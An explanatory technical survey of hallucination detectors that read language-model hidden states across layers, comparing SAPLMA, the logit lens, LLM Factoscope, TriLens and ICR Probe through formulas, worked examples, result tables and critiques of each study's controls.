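# Detecting hallucinations with classifiers that read every layer of a language model

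## Hidden states, probes and what it means to read every layer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state things that are false or unsupported, which researchers call hallucinations. Hallucinated answers tend to read just like correct ones, so they are hard to detect from the wording alone. One family of detectors asks the model the same question many times and measures how far the answers agree, which multiplies the computation required. Another family uses the numbers that the model computes while it writes a single answer. A small classifier, trained on answers already labelled correct or hallucinated, takes those numbers as input and returns a score.

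A language model computes its answer in a stack of layers, and each layer produces its own set of numbers. Most classifiers that use these numbers to detect hallucinations read only one layer. Since 2023, several research groups have built classifiers that read every layer, on the theory that one layer holds only part of the evidence. Researchers still disagree about whether these classifiers beat a single-layer classifier tuned with equal care, and whether they work on questions unlike those in their training data.

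The studies use different rules for what counts as a hallucination. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, count an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference answers (ROUGE-L) averages at least 0.7, or if a learned similarity score exceeds 0.5 for any one reference. He, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Factoscope*, check only whether the model's next word after a prompt matches a known fact. Each classifier learns its own study's rule, so scores from different papers are not directly comparable.

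### Layers, tokens and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose fixed length is called the model's width. The vector passes through the layers one after another, and a token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. Many papers call this an "activation".

A layer adds to the vector it receives and does not replace it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, write the update for one token as

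x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where x(l) is the hidden state after layer l, a(l) is the output of the layer's attention block and m(l) is the output of its feed-forward block. The attention block brings in information from other tokens in the text and weights each by its relevance. The feed-forward block, which takes x(l−1) + a(l) as its input, adds knowledge that training has stored in the model's parameters. The running total for a token is called the residual stream.

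Applying the formula repeatedly, from the first layer up, gives

x(l) = x(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(l) + m(l)

so a late hidden state is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added since. This is a good reason to think that one layer might be enough. But a total does not show its terms. Take a toy model of width 2 in which a token starts at (1, 0), the first layer adds (0, 2) and the second adds (0, −2). The hidden state after the second layer is (1, 0), exactly as if neither layer had added anything. A classifier that reads only the second layer cannot tell these two histories apart, while one that reads both layers can. Whether hallucinations leave traces that cancel in this way is a matter for experiment.

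Because each layer adds to the same vector, the hidden states of different layers sit in roughly the same space and can sensibly be compared number by number. Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) start from this property in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, where they treat the layers as one sequence.

A model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, such as Llama-2-7b, yields 4,096 numbers per token at one layer and 131,072 across all layers. For a 20-token answer, the full set is about 2.6 million numbers. *Beyond Token Probes* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025) calls this full set of hidden states, arranged as layers by tokens by width, the activation tensor. It puts the tensor's size at about 0.2 gigabytes for a 512-token answer from a model with 50 layers, and about 12.8 gigabytes for a training batch of 64 such answers. Labelled answers are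 scarce. A classifier with millions of inputs and only a few thousand labelled examples can easily fit chance patterns in its training set, so nearly every design discards or compresses part of the tensor.

Detectors differ in which hidden states they read. Some read a single token at successive layers, which are the stages of the model's computation for that token, and others read every token of the answer at a single layer. Some designs fall in between, such as that of Sharma and colleagues, which summarises all the tokens but uses only nine neighbouring layers, from 15 to 23.

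### SAPLMA, a probe on one layer and one token

The simplest detector is a probe that reads the hidden state of one token at one layer. A probe is a small classifier trained on the internal states of a frozen model, so training changes only the classifier. Many later papers compare their detectors with a probe called SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations). In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) assembled 6,084 sentences on six topics, each plainly true or false, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba". They fed each sentence to a language model and recorded the final token's hidden state at one layer, a list of 4,096 numbers. They passed these numbers to a network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, which outputs the estimated probability that the sentence is true.

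Azaria and Mitchell trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by learning facts about, say, cities. They also shuffled the labels to see how much the network could memorise. Its average accuracy on its training data fell from 86.4% with the real labels to 62.5% with random ones.

Anyone who uses a probe like this has to choose a layer. Azaria and Mitchell reasoned that the last layer would mainly serve to predict the next token and the early layers would mainly represent low-level features of the text, so they tried five layers from the middle upward. Both of their models, OPT-6.7b and Llama-2-7b, have 32 layers. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

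| Layer | OPT-6.7b, assembled sentences | Llama-2-7b, assembled sentences | OPT-6.7b, its own sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65.2 | 83.0 | 55.7 |
| 20 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 60.3 |
| 24 | 68.9 | 76.2 | 61.3 |
| 28 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 63.6 |
| 32 (last) | 64.5 | 71.1 | 61.9 |

On Llama-2-7b, the last layer scored about 12 points lower than layer 16. For the test in the last column, Azaria and Mitchell had OPT-6.7b write 245 sentences, which three people then checked, and the best layer for that model moved from 20 to 28. They did not explain the shift. Nobody can know in advance which layer will do best on the test data (the oracle layer), so later users of SAPLMA have needed a procedure for choosing one. *LUMOS* (2026) describes sweeping over the layers and keeping the one that scores best on a held-out development set. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) sweeps over six layers, picks the one that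 does best on the original statements, and uses it for altered versions of them too.

Choosing which token to read raises a similar problem. SAPLMA reads the hidden state of the final token because a language model works from left to right, so only that state can draw on the whole sentence. But it may retain little information about an earlier error. *HD-NDEs* (2025) gives the example of a right and a wrong answer to the same question that differ in the middle but end in the same words. When the hidden states are reduced to one dimension, those of the last few tokens are nearly identical across the two answers.

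Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained a separate linear classifier for every combination of layer and token position, using the first three and last three tokens of each answer, on three models and five datasets. On a dataset of questions about films, the strongest signal appeared around the middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B but in the final layers of Qwen2.5-7B. The best token was near the end of the answer for Llama and Qwen, and near the beginning for Mistral. When used on the other two models, Mistral's best position, layer 14 at the first token, scored about 7 points below each model's own best. A fixed rule for where to probe will therefore often be wrong, but this is not evidence against single-layer probes themselves, since each model would get its own probe anyway.

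SAPLMA also has a weakness that choosing a different layer or token may not fix. Its training sentences were all affirmative, and according to *Truth is Universal* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann showed that its classifier fails on negated sentences, so it had learned something narrower than truth.

Azaria and Mitchell suggested two extensions for future work: combining several layers and using the hidden states of every word. Both have drawbacks. For example, if SAPLMA's network took all 32 layers as raw input, the number of weights between its input and its first hidden layer would grow from about 1 million to about 34 million, but it would still have the same 6,084 sentences to learn from.

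### The logit lens

Instead of raw hidden states, a detector can use features computed from them at each layer. The best-known way to get such features is the logit lens. A language model finishes its computation by multiplying the final hidden state by an output matrix, which gives one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist applied this last step to the middle layers of GPT-2 as well, in the post *interpreting GPT*. The version of GPT-2 in the post has 48 layers, a width of 1,600 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The method therefore yields 48 successive predictions of the next token, one per layer, while the model itself gives only the last.

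The early predictions are often nonsense, or words that merely fit the grammar. Later ones improve, and in most of the post's examples the token the model finally chose already ranked high by the middle layers. For the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", for instance, an early prediction completed the word as "autoreceptor" and the final one as "autoregressive". One exception was a sentence that repeated the rare word "plasma", where the correct prediction appeared only in the last few layers.

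According to nostalgebraist, the logit lens works because layers add to a common vector, and because the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. Both keep the hidden states in a form that the output matrix can decode. But nostalgebraist also cautioned that hidden states probably contain information that does not show up as token predictions. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions on some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that the way a model represents a given feature can drift from layer to layer. A detector that relies on the lens has the same weakness on those models. The drift also weakens the assumption, which several of the raw-state detectors depend on, that all layers share one space.

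### AUROC

SAPLMA's results on sentences that OPT-6.7b wrote itself also show that accuracy is an awkward measure for a detector, because it depends on the cut-off as well as on how well the classifier ranks the sentences. The classifier at layer 28 was right 63.6% of the time, but it labelled roughly 70% of the sentences true, while human judges accepted only 48.6%. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the sentences to find a stricter cut-off, and accuracy on the remaining 70% was 71.3%.

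For this reason most papers in the field report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which needs no cut-off. AUROC is the chance that a random hallucinated answer gets a higher hallucination score than a random correct one, with ties counted as half. Suppose a detector gives two hallucinated answers the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and two correct answers 0.6 and 0.2. Of the four possible pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer, the hallucinated answer scores higher in all but the pair 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Some papers multiply AUROC by 100, so a "point" is a difference of 0.01.

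Sharma and colleagues point out that a detector can reach a high AUROC just by recognising hard questions, because the usual pooled AUROC compares answers to different questions. Suppose a detector scores ten answers to an easy question, nine of them correct, and ten answers to a hard question, one of them correct. If it gives every answer to the easy question a hallucination score of 0.1 and every answer to the hard one 0.9, its pooled AUROC is 0.90, although it cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones to either question. Sharma and colleagues therefore also report a within-question AUROC, which compares only answers to the same question and would be 0.5 for this detector.

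### Where the signal might lie

These detectors are based on different guesses about where signs of a hallucination appear. He and colleagues use the logit lens to track the model's eventual choice through the layers as the prediction forms. Zhang and colleagues measure how each layer updates the hidden state, and whether attention or the feed-forward block dominates the change. Suresh and colleagues, like Bar-Shalom and colleagues, train a neural network to find the pattern in the raw hidden states of every layer. *HD-NDEs* looks for the signal in the sequence of tokens, using one layer per token, usually the last, so it does not read across layers. SAPLMA started from the older view that one well-chosen layer is enough.

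## Watching the prediction form: LLM Factoscope

LLM Factoscope (He et al.) was one of the first hallucination detectors to use every layer of a language model. The paper was posted in December 2023 and appeared the following August in the Findings of ACL, a collection attached to a leading conference on language processing. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, posted the same month as Factoscope, describes probes trained at each layer in turn, which found reliable evidence of hallucination at every layer from the fifth upward. Those probes use the hidden states directly, whereas Factoscope mostly tracks how the model's next-word prediction develops through the layers.

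LLM Factoscope (He et al.) is based on the premise that a model settles steadily on an answer from layer to layer when it recalls a fact correctly, but wavers when it recalls one incorrectly. For example, a model might give its chosen token a final probability of 0.6 on two different prompts. On one prompt, the token took the lead halfway through the layers and kept it, while on the other, several candidates traded places until the last layer. The final probabilities don't distinguish these cases. A probe on the last hidden state might, if that state carries traces of the earlier changes, but the earlier layers show them directly.

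Factoscope takes all its inputs at the last token of the prompt, just before the model produces the first token of its answer. It therefore judges that first token before the rest of the answer exists. This suits prompts that a single word or name can complete, as does the study's next-word labelling rule. The design does not address how to detect one false clause in the middle of a paragraph.

### Four inputs from one prompt

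Take the prompt "The film The Shining was directed by". Stanley Kubrick directed the film, so a correct answer begins with "Stanley". Suppose one model answers "Stanley" and another answers "Steven", as in Spielberg. The table uses invented numbers to show how the logit lens might follow each answer through a 32-layer model.

| Layer | Rank of "Stanley" (correct answer) | Probability of the top token | Rank of "Steven" (wrong answer) | Probability of the top token |
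|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4,000 | 0.02 | 2,500 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 30 | 0.08 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.30 | 45 | 0.09 |
| 24 | 1 | 0.60 | 6 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 1 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.35 |

The rank columns correspond to one of Factoscope's four inputs. At each layer, He and colleagues rank all tokens with the logit lens and record the rank of the token the model finally chose. They track the chosen token, so the detector does not need to know the right answer. For the second model, that token is "Steven", which climbs to third place, drops to 45th and recovers only near the end.

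Another input records the probabilities of the top k tokens at each layer, where k is a small fixed number. The table shows only the highest of these probabilities. The others matter because they show how far ahead the top token is. A top token at 0.35 is nearly tied with a runner-up at 0.33 but far ahead of one at 0.02.

A third compares the top k tokens of each layer with those of the next. If the top three tokens at layer 20 are "Stanley", "Steven" and "Kubrick", the similarity is high when layer 21 has the same three in a different order and low when it has "a", "the" and "American". A 32-layer model gives 31 such comparisons. A prediction that keeps changing should produce low values in the later layers.

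The remaining input is the activation map, a grid of the activations at the last prompt token with one row per layer. It is by far the largest of the four inputs, with thousands of numbers in each row. It is also the only one that is not projected onto the vocabulary, so it keeps information that the logit lens misses.

The ranks need to be transformed before a classifier can use them, because the gap between ranks 1 and 2 matters much more than the gap between 4,000 and 4,001. The formula that He and colleagues print gives about 1 for a token at rank 1 and about 10 million for a token at rank 2. This is probably a misprint, since the token at rank 1 should get the higher value. The plain reciprocal, 1/rank, gives 1, 0.5, 0.33 and so on, which is what the method needs. For the first model in the table, the sequence would be 0.00025, 0.03, 0.5, 1, 1. Anyone reproducing the detector should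 settle this point before comparing results.

### The networks and the triplet loss

Each input goes to its own network, which compresses it into a short vector. The activation map, the top-k probabilities and the top-k similarities form grids, and each goes to a ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network originally designed to recognise images. The ranks form a sequence, with one number per layer, and go to a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running memory. A final step merges the four vectors into one.

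Convolution looks for patterns among neighbouring cells, which only partly suits an activation map. Neighbouring rows are successive layers, so patterns down a column can be meaningful, but the order of the numbers within a row is arbitrary. Swapping columns 7 and 3,000 throughout the data would lose no information, yet it would change which cells the convolution processes together. The network can still learn from the map, but convolution helps it less than it would with a photograph.

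He and colleagues train the networks with a triplet loss. Each training step uses an anchor example a, a positive example p with the same label as the anchor, and a negative example n with the other label. The same weights process all three, an arrangement known as a Siamese network. The loss is

L = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

where d is the distance between two output vectors and m is a fixed margin. The loss is zero once the negative example lies farther from the anchor than the positive one does, by at least m. Suppose m is 1, the positive example lies at distance 0.8 and the negative one at 1.2. The loss is 0.8 − 1.2 + 1 = 0.6, and training adjusts the weights to pull the first closer and push the second away. When the distances reach 0.3 and 1.5, the sum is −0.2, the loss is 0 and this triplet has nothing more to teach.

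One advantage of this loss is that a modest set of labelled examples yields many triplets. A thousand correct and a thousand hallucinated answers can form almost two billion. All of them reuse the same 2,000 answers, so the network trains on many more comparisons but no additional facts.

After training, the detector keeps a support set of labelled examples and gives each new prompt the label of the nearest one. If the vector for the *Shining* prompt is closest to an example labelled "hallucinated", the prompt gets that label too. New examples can be added to the set without retraining. However, a single mislabelled neighbour can decide a case. The detector also doesn't output a probability, so there is no natural score on which to set a threshold when false alarms are worse than misses.

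### Accuracy, and where the gain comes from

He and colleagues tested Factoscope on six language models with between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters, and it classified 96.1% to 98.3% of answers correctly. Two single-layer baselines reached 78.5% to 88.8%. These results are for kinds of fact that also occur in the training set. He and colleagues tested unseen kinds of fact separately.

This large gap is weak evidence that reading every layer helps, because Factoscope's extra features or larger classifier could also account for much of the gain. Its features include ranks and probabilities over the vocabulary, which a probe on one hidden state lacks. Its three ResNet18s have more than 30 million weights in total, assuming the standard size of about 11 million each, while SAPLMA's network has about 1 million.

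The ablations in LLM Factoscope, which remove or change one part of the system at a time, only partly separate the effect of reading every layer from the effects of the features and the classifier. They vary which of the four sub-models are used, the value of k, and the type of network. Leaving out a sub-model gives an idea of what its input adds to the others. But each input covers every layer, so the detector still reads all the layers when one is removed. No ablation changes only the number of layers while keeping the features and classifier fixed.

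In the most telling ablation, He and colleagues replaced one of the ResNet18s with another kind of network, and accuracy fell to 73.6%. This was about 5 points below the lowest score of either single-layer baseline, even though the detector still read all the layers. So reading every layer gave no advantage unless the network suited the input. The figure doesn't measure what the layers contribute, because a poorly matched network may have failed to train.

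A cleaner test would train the same network first on a single row of the activation map and then on all of them, and would train a simple linear classifier on the ranks and probabilities. Unlike Factoscope, *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025) includes a comparison close to this. For its baselines, it rebuilds earlier designs around the same small network, so that they differ only in how they use the layers. One design stacks all the layers as input to a single classifier, and another trains a separate model for each layer and combines their predictions.

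### Does wrong recall really waver?

The premise can also be tested without the detector. Three months after Factoscope, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, studied facts that a model knows but sometimes gets wrong. They wrote several phrasings for each kind of fact, over 30,000 prompts in total, and kept the facts that Llama-2-7B-chat got right under one phrasing and wrong under another. For example, the model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics. Given "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it replied that this was not clear from the biographical information. Because both prompts ask about the same fact, a difference in the layers cannot come from one fact being more obscure than the other.

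With the logit lens, Jiang and colleagues found that the token of a correct answer takes the lead well before the last layer and keeps it, while the token of a wrong answer becomes visible only in about the last two layers. This fits Factoscope's premise reasonably well. The results differed when they repeated the analysis with the tuned lens, which trains a small correction for each layer before decoding it. Correct tokens started near zero and rose steeply around layer 20 of 32, while wrong tokens were often present from the first layers and remained present throughout, without a steep rise. By this measure, a hallucination can be steadier across layers than a correct answer. Jiang and colleagues interpret the early wrong tokens as guesses that the model forms before it has finished processing the question.

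The rank statistics in LLM Factoscope also suggest that the rank input is less informative than it looks. Before the output layer, the token the model eventually chose reached first place about 78% of the time when it was correct and 68% when it was wrong. It reached the top five in about 93% of cases either way. The highest rank a token reaches therefore separates correct from wrong answers only weakly, and most of the usable signal must lie in when the token climbs and how sharply.

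The clear difference was in the ranking of the correct token, which reached first place only 31% of the time on prompts that the model got wrong. In some of those cases it surfaced in the middle layers and then faded, and Jiang and colleagues attribute much of the fading to the feed-forward blocks. More often it never surfaced. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024) reports much the same result from applying the logit lens to the feed-forward outputs at the last token of the subject, which in the *Shining* example would be the end of the film's title. For a large share of hallucinated answers, the true answer stayed outside the top 1% of the vocabulary at every layer, which means outside the first 320 tokens in a vocabulary of 32,000. If the right answer never competes with the wrong one, there may be little wavering to detect.

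Jiang and colleagues also built a much simpler detector than Factoscope. Its input is a single curve, the probability of the model's chosen token at each layer. Its classifier is a support vector machine (SVM), which separates two groups by the widest possible gap. The table gives the detector's accuracy in percent.

| Model | Logit-lens curve | Tuned-lens curve | Both curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 83.9 | 85.4 | 87.9 |
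| Llama-2-13B-chat | 84.9 | 84.0 | 87.8 |
| OPT-6.7B | 85.6 | 85.8 | 86.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 82.4 | 76.4 | 82.2 |

With both curves, a few dozen numbers per prompt, the SVM thus scored 82% to 88%. Factoscope's 96% to 98% comes from different data, so the gap is little evidence that its extra components help. The SVM scores may also be somewhat generous. Jiang and colleagues shuffled all the curves and set aside 20% for testing, so one phrasing of a fact could be in the training set and another in the test set. They also included no single-layer baseline, so it is unclear whether the full curve works better than the value at its best layer.

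### A smaller detector with more controls

The nearest descendant of Factoscope's approach is TriLens. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *TriLens*, apply the logit lens at every layer to the output of the attention block, the output of the feed-forward block and the residual stream. From each they keep one number, the entropy of the resulting probabilities:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. Two tokens at 0.5 each give 0.69, and two at 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. It takes no account of which tokens are involved, so TriLens drops the identities that Factoscope's similarity input depends on. Gemma-2-9B, with 42 layers, yields 126 numbers per answer, and Llama-3-8B, with 32, yields 96.

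Yang and colleagues tested TriLens on three models and four question-answering datasets, and compared it with SAPLMA and with ICR Probe, Zhang and colleagues' detector, which reads one number per layer. They report separate results for each of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, and the table shows their averages.

| Detector | Classifier | Input | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | small neural network | hidden states of selected layers | 0.767 |
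| ICR Probe | small neural network | one update score per layer | 0.788 |
| Residual-stream entropy only | logistic regression | one entropy per layer | 0.814 |
| TriLens | logistic regression | three entropies per layer | 0.878 |
| TriLens | small neural network | three entropies per layer | 0.909 |

Factoscope has no counterpart to the logistic regression rows. A logistic regression on 126 inputs has 127 parameters, far fewer than three ResNet18s, yet it scores 11 points above SAPLMA on average. Features computed across the layers can evidently work without a big classifier. The neural network adds about 3 points more. Comparing the third and fourth rows also partly answers the question about kinds of feature. With the same classifier and layers, adding the attention and feed-forward entropies to the residual stream features raises the score by 6 points.

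To show that the gain does not come from having three times as many inputs, Yang and colleagues fed the logistic regression three copies of the residual-stream entropies, and the score barely moved. This control is weaker than it sounds, because a linear classifier gains nothing from copies of its inputs. In a stricter and more persuasive check, they reduced the three entropies to one number per layer and retrained the neural network, and the advantage remained.

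The comparison with a single layer is less secure. Yang and colleagues describe SAPLMA's input only as activations "from selected layers" and do not explain the selection, so a carefully tuned probe might have done better. SAPLMA had the best score in one of the twelve combinations, with 0.830 against 0.810 for TriLens on Qwen2.5-7B and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. It also beat the residual-stream entropies alone in three of the twelve. In this experiment, the model read finished answers that already contained any wrong tokens, so entropy may rise because the model is reacting to an odd word. Factoscope has to judge before the answer begins.

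Yang and colleagues also tested wavering by measuring how far the prediction at each layer differs from the final one, a quantity used in earlier research to steer a model's output towards true statements. As a detector on Llama-3-8B, these differences reached an AUROC of 0.762 to 0.893 across the four datasets, lower than TriLens on every one, and adding them to the entropies changed the average by less than 0.001. They did worst on HaluEval, a set of questions with ready-made hallucinated answers. There the middle layers had already converged on the final prediction for both correct and hallucinated answers, so there was almost no difference to measure. Factoscope's similarity input compares neighbouring layers, not each layer with the last, but it would face the same difficulty wherever predictions settle early.

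## Measuring how each layer changes the hidden state: ICR Probe and layer differences

The logit lens shows a hidden state only through the next word it would predict. A detector can also leave the vocabulary aside and measure how each layer moves the hidden state. A layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so subtracting the hidden state before the layer from the one after it gives exactly what that layer contributed:

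Δx(l) = x(l) − x(l−1) = a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) and m(l) are again the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks. Such differences expose updates that cancel out, like the two that took a token from (1, 0) to (1, 2) and back in the earlier toy model. Even one number per layer can reveal them. The cosine distance between two vectors is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. Here it is 0.55 at each step, and it would be 0 at each step if neither layer had done anything.

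Raw differences between layers take up as much space as the hidden states themselves, so these detectors also have to discard most of the available data. ICR Probe (Zhang et al., ACL 2025) keeps one number per layer.

### The ICR score

The ICR ("information contribution to residual stream") score is meant to show whether a layer's update came mainly from attention or from the feed-forward block. Zhang and colleagues compare two distributions over the tokens of the text. One describes which tokens the layer attended to, and the other describes which tokens its update resembles. They don't compare the sizes of a(l) and m(l) because the feed-forward block takes the attention output as part of its input, so m(l) may only amplify what attention has just brought in.

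For token i at layer l, the computation has three steps:

1. Each attention head rates every context token j by how well its key vector matches the query vector of token i. Averaging these ratings over the heads and applying the softmax gives the attention distribution A.
2. The update is compared with the hidden state of every context token through p(i, j) = Δx(i) · x(j) / ‖x(i)‖, with all states taken after layer l. A second softmax turns these values into the projection distribution P, in which a token has a large share if the update points towards its hidden state.
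3. The ICR score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between P and A over the 20 tokens with the highest attention.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. With M = (P + A)/2, it is

JSD(P, A) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ A log(A/M)

With base-2 logarithms it is measured in bits and runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1.

Suppose a layer's attention over three context tokens is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the projection distribution is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Their average M is (0.65, 0.25, 0.1). The Kullback-Leibler divergences of the two distributions from M are about 0.0105 and 0.0096 bits, and the score is their average, about 0.01 bits. If the projection distribution is (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), the update most resembles the token that the layer attended to least, and the score rises to about 0.37 bits.

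### Does a high score mean that the feed-forward block dominates?

According to Zhang and colleagues, a low score means that attention drives the update, and a high score means that the feed-forward block does. The formula supports this reading only loosely, because attention multiplies the hidden states of the context tokens by learned matrices before adding the result to the residual stream. That result can point in any direction.

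Suppose three context tokens have perpendicular hidden states of length 1, with attention (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) as before. The feed-forward block adds nothing, the current token's own state has length 1, and the comparison leaves that token out for simplicity. If the matrices pass the hidden states through unchanged, the projections are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The softmax flattens them to about (0.46, 0.28, 0.25), so the score is 0.05 even though the copying is perfect. If the matrices reverse the sign of everything they pass on, the distribution becomes (0.22, 0.37, 0.41) and the score rises to 0.18, more than three times as high, although the feed-forward block still adds nothing.

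The score can also miss an update that comes entirely from the feed-forward block. Suppose the attention block spreads its attention evenly and adds nothing to the hidden state, while the feed-forward block adds a vector perpendicular to every context state. All the projections are then 0, so the softmax gives equal weights, which match the attention weights exactly. The score is 0, which on the proposed reading would mean that the update came entirely from attention.

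On Qwen2.5-7B, ICR scores were low in layers 0 to 3, peaked around layers 10 to 15 and fell again after layer 21. Zhang and colleagues conclude that attention dominates the early and late layers and the feed-forward blocks dominate the middle ones. But they also cite a 2023 study of arithmetic by Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, which they summarise as finding the reverse. Arithmetic may differ from answering questions, but they do not discuss the conflict. They also did not check the score against a direct measure, such as the lengths of a(l) and m(l), or against the effect of switching off one of the blocks.

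The score is safer to read as the mismatch between the tokens a layer attended to and the tokens its update resembles. This mismatch could still be a useful sign of hallucination, whatever its cause.

The paper's formula for the score divides by the length of x(i), but its text uses the length of x(j). Only dividing by the length of x(j) gives a true projection length. With x(i), a context token whose hidden state is twice as long gets twice the value before the softmax. The paper also averages the heads before the softmax, so a head that ignores a token can almost cancel another head's strong attention to it. For example, if one head gives the first of two tokens a weight of 0.9 and another gives it 0.001, the average weight is 0.45, but the paper's procedure gives about 0.09. The attention distribution in the score can therefore differ a good deal from the weights that the model used.

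### From scores to a classifier

Each token in an answer has one ICR score per layer. Zhang and colleagues average these scores over the tokens, which leaves one number per layer (28 for Qwen2.5-7B, 32 for Llama-3-8B and 42 for Gemma-2-9B). These numbers go into a network with hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 units and a single output. For 42 inputs, this network has 15,873 weights and biases, not counting the few hundred parameters of its normalisation steps. It is this small because its input size does not depend on the width of the language model.

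Zhang and colleagues report that SAPLMA has 110,000 parameters. The version Azaria and Mitchell published has about 1.1 million for hidden states of width 4,096, so either the 110,000 figure is a misprint or Zhang and colleagues used a much smaller network as their baseline.

The depth of the probe's network mattered a great deal. With Gemma-2 on TriviaQA, AUROC rose from 0.641 with one layer to 0.740 with two, 0.789 with three and 0.800 with four, and a fifth added almost nothing. If "one layer" means a single set of weights, that version is logistic regression. The paper's algorithm listing also shows logistic regression, so the listing and the four-layer network in the text can't both describe the detector that produced the main results. The ICR scores appear to need a non-linear classifier to be of much use, whereas TriLens got most of its performance from a plain logistic regression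 on its entropies.

Zhang and colleagues sampled 10,000 examples from each of four datasets and used 80% for training and 20% for testing. SQuAD tests reading comprehension, and HotpotQA questions require combining several facts. The table compares the AUROC of ICR Probe and SAPLMA.

| Model | Detector | HaluEval | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | ICR Probe | 0.844 | 0.814 | 0.841 | 0.800 |
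| Gemma-2-9B | SAPLMA | 0.810 | 0.718 | 0.819 | 0.775 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ICR Probe | 0.800 | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.768 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SAPLMA | 0.780 | 0.693 | 0.775 | 0.823 |
| Llama-3-8B | ICR Probe | 0.760 | 0.763 | 0.798 | 0.733 |
| Llama-3-8B | SAPLMA | 0.724 | 0.711 | 0.770 | 0.765 |

ICR Probe wins 10 of the 12 comparisons and is about 2.5 points ahead on average. It loses on TriviaQA with Qwen2.5 and Llama-3, by about 5 and 3 points. Much of the average lead comes from SQuAD, where ICR Probe is 5 to 10 points ahead, compared with about 1 point on average over the other three datasets. With 2,000 test answers, half of them hallucinated, an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 1 point, so several of the smaller leads could be noise. Zhang and colleagues averaged several runs but don't report the spread.

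They also tested Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 14 billion parameters, and ICR Probe won all eight comparisons by nearly 4 points on average. SAPLMA's win on TriviaQA with the 7-billion model looks odd beside these results. Its AUROC was 0.752 on the 3-billion model, 0.823 on the 7-billion model and 0.776 on the 14-billion model, while ICR Probe's rose from 0.763 to 0.768 to 0.785.

It is unclear whether SAPLMA was well tuned, because Zhang and colleagues say that it uses the hidden states of "specific layers" without naming them. Their own detector also had settings to choose, including the depth of its network and the number of context tokens, and they describe no development set separate from the training and test data. If they chose these settings on the test data, ICR Probe's scores are slightly too high. The choice of token count probably had little effect, since using 30 tokens instead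 of 20 changed AUROC by at most 1.4 points.

### Which parts of the score matter

Zhang and colleagues ran their ablations on Gemma-2. They replaced the attention distribution with a uniform one, so the score measures only how much the update's similarity to the context tokens varies from token to token. They also removed blocks of layers from the input. The last row repeats SAPLMA's results for comparison.

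| Input | HaluEval | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ICR scores | 0.844 | 0.814 | 0.841 | 0.800 |
| Projections without attention | 0.799 | 0.777 | 0.783 | 0.772 |
| Without layers 0–13 | 0.783 | 0.805 | 0.813 | 0.789 |
| Without layers 15–28 | 0.777 | 0.758 | 0.742 | 0.720 |
| Without layers 29–41 | 0.729 | 0.792 | 0.794 | 0.766 |
| SAPLMA | 0.810 | 0.718 | 0.819 | 0.775 |

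Most of the signal comes from the projections. On HaluEval, they score 0.799 alone, compared with 0.844 for the full detector. This gives them 87% of the full detector's improvement over guessing. But without attention, the detector scores below SAPLMA on every dataset except SQuAD. ICR Probe's lead on Gemma-2 therefore depends on attention, which SAPLMA does not use, and not only on reading more layers.

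Removing the middle layers reduces detection performance the most on three of the four datasets, by 6 to 10 points. On HaluEval, removing the last layers has a larger effect, a drop of 11.5 points. This makes it hard to choose one block of layers that works for every dataset. However, the ablation removes a third of the layers at a time and never tests a single layer alone, so it can't show how much a detector gains from reading all of them.

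On HaluEval, Zhang and colleagues used the ICR score of each Qwen2.5 layer directly as a detector, with no trained network. The best layer, the eleventh, reached 0.769, and ten layers exceeded 0.7. ICR Probe, which reads all the layers and adds a trained network, reached 0.800 on the same dataset, about 3 points above the best single layer. The comparison favours the single layer because it was chosen after the results were known, but it also favours the probe because only the probe could learn a non-linear rule.

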